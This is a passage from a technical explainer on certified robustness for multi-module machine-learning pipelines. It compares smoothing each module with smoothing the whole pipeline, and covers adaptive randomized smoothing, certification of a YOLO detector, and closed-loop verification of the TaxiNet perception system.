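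The image classifiers that Sun and colleagues build on are pipelines of this kind. A diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, cleans up each noisy copy, and a separate network classifies the result. Neither network has its own certificate, but smoothing the two as one with σ = 0.5 gave correct, certified answers on 64.4% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) smooths methods that mark the pixels behind a classifier's decision, so the output need not be a single class.

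The certificate covers only changes to the scan. Every module must also work on noisy input, and a code reader trained on clean scans may fail to do so.

### Two modules by both routes

Suppose two modules read the same noisy copies of a scan and are right on 95% and 97% of them. Smoothing each module separately gives radii of 1.645σ and 1.881σ, so the minimum rule certifies 1.645σ. If the final answer needs both outputs, the radius for the whole pipeline depends on how often both modules are right on the same copy.

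| Errors on the noisy copies | Both right | Whole-pipeline radius | Minimum rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never coincide | 92% | 1.405σ | 1.645σ |
| Are independent | 92.15% | 1.415σ | 1.645σ |
| Coincide as far as possible | 95% | 1.645σ | 1.645σ |

An engineer who knows only the separate votes has to assume a joint vote of 92%, from the union bound. Running the modules together measures the joint vote and may raise the radius, to at most 1.645σ. Two modules cannot both be right more often than the weaker one is, so if both use the same σ, smoothing the whole pipeline never gives a larger radius here than the minimum rule.

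One certificate for the whole pipeline can give a larger radius when the final answer tolerates some module errors. Suppose three signature detectors are each right on 95% of the copies. The minimum rule certifies their majority answer to 1.645σ. If their errors are independent, the majority is right on 99.3% of the copies, and smoothing the whole pipeline gives 2.44σ. In the worst case, two detectors fail together on 7.5% of the copies, and smoothing the whole pipeline gives only 1.44σ. The engineer doesn't have to assume either case, because the vote over the copies directly measures how often the majority is right.

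The two routes can also return different answers. Suppose the office accepts a form only if two checks both pass. Each check passes on 60% of the noisy copies, but both pass on only 30%. If the office smooths the checks separately, each passes by majority vote, so the office accepts the form with a certified radius of 0.25σ. If it smooths the pipeline as a whole, 70% of the copies lead to a rejection, so it rejects the form with a certified radius of 0.52σ. Both certificates are valid, but each covers only the system smoothed in that way, so the office has to install the version it certified.

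Sampling takes about the same amount of computation either way when the modules share one batch of noisy copies. Smoothing the whole pipeline requires only one vote in service, so only that vote can end in an abstention. Separate smoothing lets each module use the noise level that suits it, and a module that takes a lot of computation can have a deterministic certificate instead. When a supplier replaces one module, the office has to recertify only that module if the certificates are separate, but any change invalidates a certificate for the whole pipeline.

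### Adaptive Randomized Smoothing

In some pipelines, a later module returns to the original input to examine a part that an earlier module selected. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh et al., 2024) certifies such pipelines when noise is added to the input each time a module reads it.

1. The first stage adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ₁ to the input and computes anything it likes from the result.
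2. The second stage goes back to the original input, processes it in a way that may depend on the first stage's result, and adds fresh noise with standard deviation σ₂.
3. Any further stages do the same, each using all the earlier results.
4. A final classifier reads all the noisy results and returns a class.

Repeating the run many times gives a vote p for the leading class. The certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), where

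1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + … .

Two stages, each with noise of 0.707, give the same certificate as one stage with noise of 0.5. Ten equal stages would each need noise of 1.58 to match it.

The formula comes from differential privacy, which limits how well anyone can tell from a random output which of two similar datasets produced it. Here the two datasets are the original image and an altered one. If they differ by r, a stage with noise σᵢ makes them distinguishable to a degree r/σᵢ. By a composition theorem, the squares of these ratios add up, even when each stage depends on earlier results. The square root of their sum is r/σ, the same as for a single stage with noise σ, so the usual radius follows. The theorem assumes that no stage enlarges a change before adding noise. If a stage does, it needs proportionally more noise.

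The result is easy to see when the stages don't depend on each other, because two noisy copies of an image, each with noise of 0.707, can be averaged into one copy with noise of 0.5. Lyu and colleagues call it "perhaps surprising" that letting the second stage adapt to the first does not reduce the radius.

Sun and colleagues' selector doesn't have to divide the noise this way, because it chooses from a short list and its choice can have its own certificate. Lyu and colleagues instead pass on a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Almost any perturbation would change the mask slightly, so no vote could keep it unchanged.

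The mask reduces the noise needed against an attacker with an ℓ∞ limit. If each of an image's d values can change by up to r, the image can change by up to r√d in the ℓ2 norm. After the image is multiplied by a mask w, this limit becomes r‖w‖₂. A mask that keeps a quarter of the pixels and blacks out the rest halves the limit, so the second stage needs only half the noise for the same guarantee. Sun and colleagues object that the method does not extend to the ℓ2 norm. They are right about the mask's benefit, since an attacker can put the whole ℓ2 change into the pixels that remain, but the composition theorem itself holds in ℓ2.

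Lyu and colleagues compared the adaptive mask with ordinary smoothing and with a single learned mask for all images. In one test, they placed CIFAR-10 pictures at random along the edges of larger, irrelevant backgrounds. Another test was to detect whether the mouth was slightly open in randomly cropped photographs from CelebA, a collection of faces. They gave each stage noise of √2·σ, so that the two stages together match ordinary smoothing at σ. The table shows accuracy at radius 0.

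| Test | σ | Ordinary smoothing | One mask for all images | Adaptive mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no background | 0.5 | 63.6% | 64.8% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10 on 96 × 96 background | 0.5 | 56.6% | 59.5% | 69.8% |
| CIFAR-10 on 96 × 96 background | 1.0 | 33.8% | 36.9% | 56.3% |
| CelebA | 0.5 | 91.0% | 91.7% | 94.3% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 57.2% | – | 57.4% |

The adaptive mask helps most when much of the image is irrelevant and the relevant part moves around. On CelebA, it raised certified accuracy from 45.0% to 79.3% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.004, or about 1/255. On ImageNet, it raised certified accuracy only from 48.9% to 50.5% at radius 0.001. The CIFAR-10 results use 200 test images and α = 0.05 rather than the usual 0.001. Certifying one CIFAR-10 image took about 26 seconds, compared with 12 for ordinary smoothing.

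### Other ways to share out the noise

The formula above requires noise levels fixed in advance. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) allows each stage's noise level to be set during the run, as long as the sum of the 1/σᵢ² terms stays within a total fixed beforehand. The system starts from pure noise and builds an image in 20 steps, mixing in a little of the original at each step until the sum reaches that total.

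On 250 ImageNet images with a total equivalent to σ = 1.5, the best version reached 46.8% accuracy at radius 0. An earlier multi-step method reached 45.6%, only three images fewer, and cleaning each copy in one step reached 38.4%. At σ = 1.0, one-step cleaning was the most accurate. Shpilevskiy and colleagues report certified accuracy only at radius 0, so the benefit at larger radii is unknown.

Adding 1/σ² makes no sense when a pipeline combines different kinds of randomness, such as random training followed by noisy inputs. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) instead describes each stage by a curve of pairs (ε, δ) and merges the curves numerically. Here ε is a privacy parameter, not an error rate. Each pair on the merged curve guarantees that a result with probability P on the original data keeps a probability of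 at least e^(−ε)(P − δ) after the permitted changes, which may affect the training data and the test image together. The engineer uses the pair that gives the best bound. For example, if the merged curve contains ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.05, a result with a probability of 95% stays above 66%.

An older rule gives smaller radii. Phan, Thai and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning*, present StoBatch, a method that adds Laplace noise, which has heavier tails than Gaussian noise, both to the input and to a hidden layer. If the input noise alone would certify a radius κ and the hidden-layer noise alone a radius φ, StoBatch certifies

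κφ/(κ + φ).

With Laplace noise, privacy losses grow in proportion to the perturbation and add, so the reciprocals of the radii also add. Radii of 0.8 and 0.5 therefore give a combined radius of 0.31. With Gaussian noise, the squares of the reciprocals add, and the same radii would give 0.42.

Both results are below the smaller of the two radii because both noisy computations read the original input, and each gives an attacker some influence. If the hidden layer received only the noisy input, its own noise would be part of the black box, and the input noise alone would certify the full 0.8 for the same final scores. Only stages that read the original input reduce the radius that can be certified.

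### An object detector with its box filter

Smoothing certifies a voting version of a pipeline, whereas *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee for an unmodified one. YOLO is a family of networks that find objects in images by proposing thousands of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. A filter then drops boxes with low scores and, where boxes of the same class overlap heavily, keeps only the one with the highest score. The guarantee is meant to rule out the disappearance of an object, which happens when no remaining box both has the right class and overlaps the true box enough.

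1. Run the network on randomly perturbed copies of the image, and find a range for each output number such that nearly all perturbed copies stay within the ranges.
2. Use a solver to check that the filter keeps a correct box for every combination of outputs within the ranges.
3. If the solver finds a combination that fails, estimate from more samples how close the network can come to it. If the network stays clear of it, remove the surrounding region and repeat step 2.

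The first step uses one batch of samples to set the relative widths of the ranges, then a fresh batch to find a single factor that stretches them all. Only that factor needs a guarantee, so there is no separate statistical test for each output, and the number of samples required doesn't grow with the number of outputs.

The sum rule then applies twice. The ranges may miss up to 0.99% of perturbed copies, and one refinement may wrongly exclude another 0.99%, so the object survives on at least 98% of copies. Each of these two bounds has about a 0.99% chance of being false, which gives 98% confidence. This takes 37,000 runs of the network in total, whereas Liu and colleagues calculate that an existing sampling method would need more than 11 million.

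The experiments used eight YOLO models and 100 photographs containing over 520 objects, with perturbations of size 1/255 and 2/255. In a check with a million random perturbations, at least 98.6% of the certified detections proved robust, and the method had certified between 85% and 97% of the robust detections.

This method lets boxes change places as long as a correct one survives, whereas separate certificates would have to keep every box and every comparison between boxes unchanged. Like Yang and colleagues' sensing-reasoning pipelines, the method carries ranges through a rule-based step, so it needs an exact description of that step. Its guarantee is weaker because the 98% refers to random perturbations from a known distribution, and an attacker could search for perturbations in the other 2%.

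### When outputs affect later inputs

All the methods so far assume the pipeline runs once. In a vehicle, it runs in a loop where a wrong position estimate leads to wrong steering, which changes the next camera image. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) verifies such loops with a probabilistic model.

The analysis divides the vehicle's possible positions and headings into a finite number of states. For each state, it counts how often the network returns each estimate on a set of test images. The controller and the laws of motion then determine the next state for each estimate, which gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. A stretch of driving under fixed conditions can then be summarized by the probability of an error from each starting state and the probabilities of finishing in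 each safe state.

To combine stretches, we follow these probabilities from one stretch to the next. In an example from the paper, a stretch that starts in state 1 ends in an error with probability 0.2, in state 1 with probability 0.6 and in state 2 with probability 0.2. A stretch that starts in state 2 ends in an error with probability 0.1. The error probability over two stretches starting from state 1 is therefore 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34. Adding the worst-case error probability for each stretch would give 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.40.

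The main test used TaxiNet, a Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's heading and its distance from the taxiway centreline. Its heading estimates were right on 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. The table covers two stretches of 20 steps each, for an aircraft that has at least a 90% probability of starting centred and aligned. An error means the aircraft strays too far from the centreline.

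| Lighting | Worst-case error probability |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One model of all the images pooled | 30.7% |

Adding the network's error rate of nearly 9% over 40 bright steps would give about 350%, which guarantees nothing. The model gives 3.0% because the controller can usually recover from a wrong estimate before the aircraft strays too far. Pooling the images would have hidden how much the result depends on the light.

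In a second test, with a simulated model car, the error probability was zero on a straight track, 6.9% over four right turns, and 33.8% over four left turns.

If nobody knows the order of the conditions in advance, Watson and colleagues look for a requirement on the starting state that every type of stretch preserves. If a stretch that starts in a state meeting this requirement fails with probability at most e, then k stretches fail with probability at most 1 − (1 − e)ᵏ. When all stretches are bright, e is 0.01 and the bound is 9.6% after ten stretches. For any mixture of bright and dark stretches, e is 0.306 and the bound reaches 84% after five.

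The figures in the table are exact for the model, while the bounds for any number of stretches may be too high. Neither is guaranteed for a real aircraft. Watson and colleagues assume that the network's estimates depend only on the lighting and the current state, so a smudge on the lens that causes the same mistake 20 times in a row would violate this assumption. They also use the observed frequencies as true probabilities, without allowing for sampling error. For one state, the network was tested on more than 200 bright images and never gave one particular wrong estimate, so the model treats that estimate as impossible, although its true rate could be about 1%. They advise taking the error probabilities "with a grain of salt" and using the analysis mainly to find weak conditions.

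### Which route to take

An engineer can also use both approaches, for example by smoothing two closely linked modules as one and combining the resulting certificate with a supplier's certificate for a third. The table gives the best starting point for common situations.

| Situation | Route | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers provide certificates, but nobody can run the modules together | Minimum rule, or the gain rule for a chain | Needs no joint access |
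| Several modules read one input, and the answer needs every output | Minimum rule | At equal noise, its radius is at least as large as that of the whole |
| A long chain has large or unknown gains | Smooth the whole pipeline | Avoids the product of gains |
| Many modules vote, or the answer tolerates some errors | Smooth the whole pipeline | The final vote can be stronger than any module's |
| Suppliers often replace modules | Separate certificates | Only the new module, and any that read its output, need recertifying |
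| Thousands of runs per input cost too much | Deterministic certificates with the minimum or gain rule | Needs no noise samples |
| A later stage re-reads the input, guided by a detailed earlier result | Adaptive Randomized Smoothing | Certifies the adaptation, at about twice the computing cost in Lyu and colleagues' test |
| Only random disturbances matter, and a rule-based filter comes last | Liu and colleagues' ranges and solver | Covers the unmodified pipeline with 37,000 runs |
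| Outputs affect later inputs | Watson and colleagues' state model | Accounts for recovery and for accumulated error, but needs labelled data for every state and condition |
| Only the failure rate on ordinary inputs matters | Direct audit | One limit for the whole pipeline, however many modules it has |
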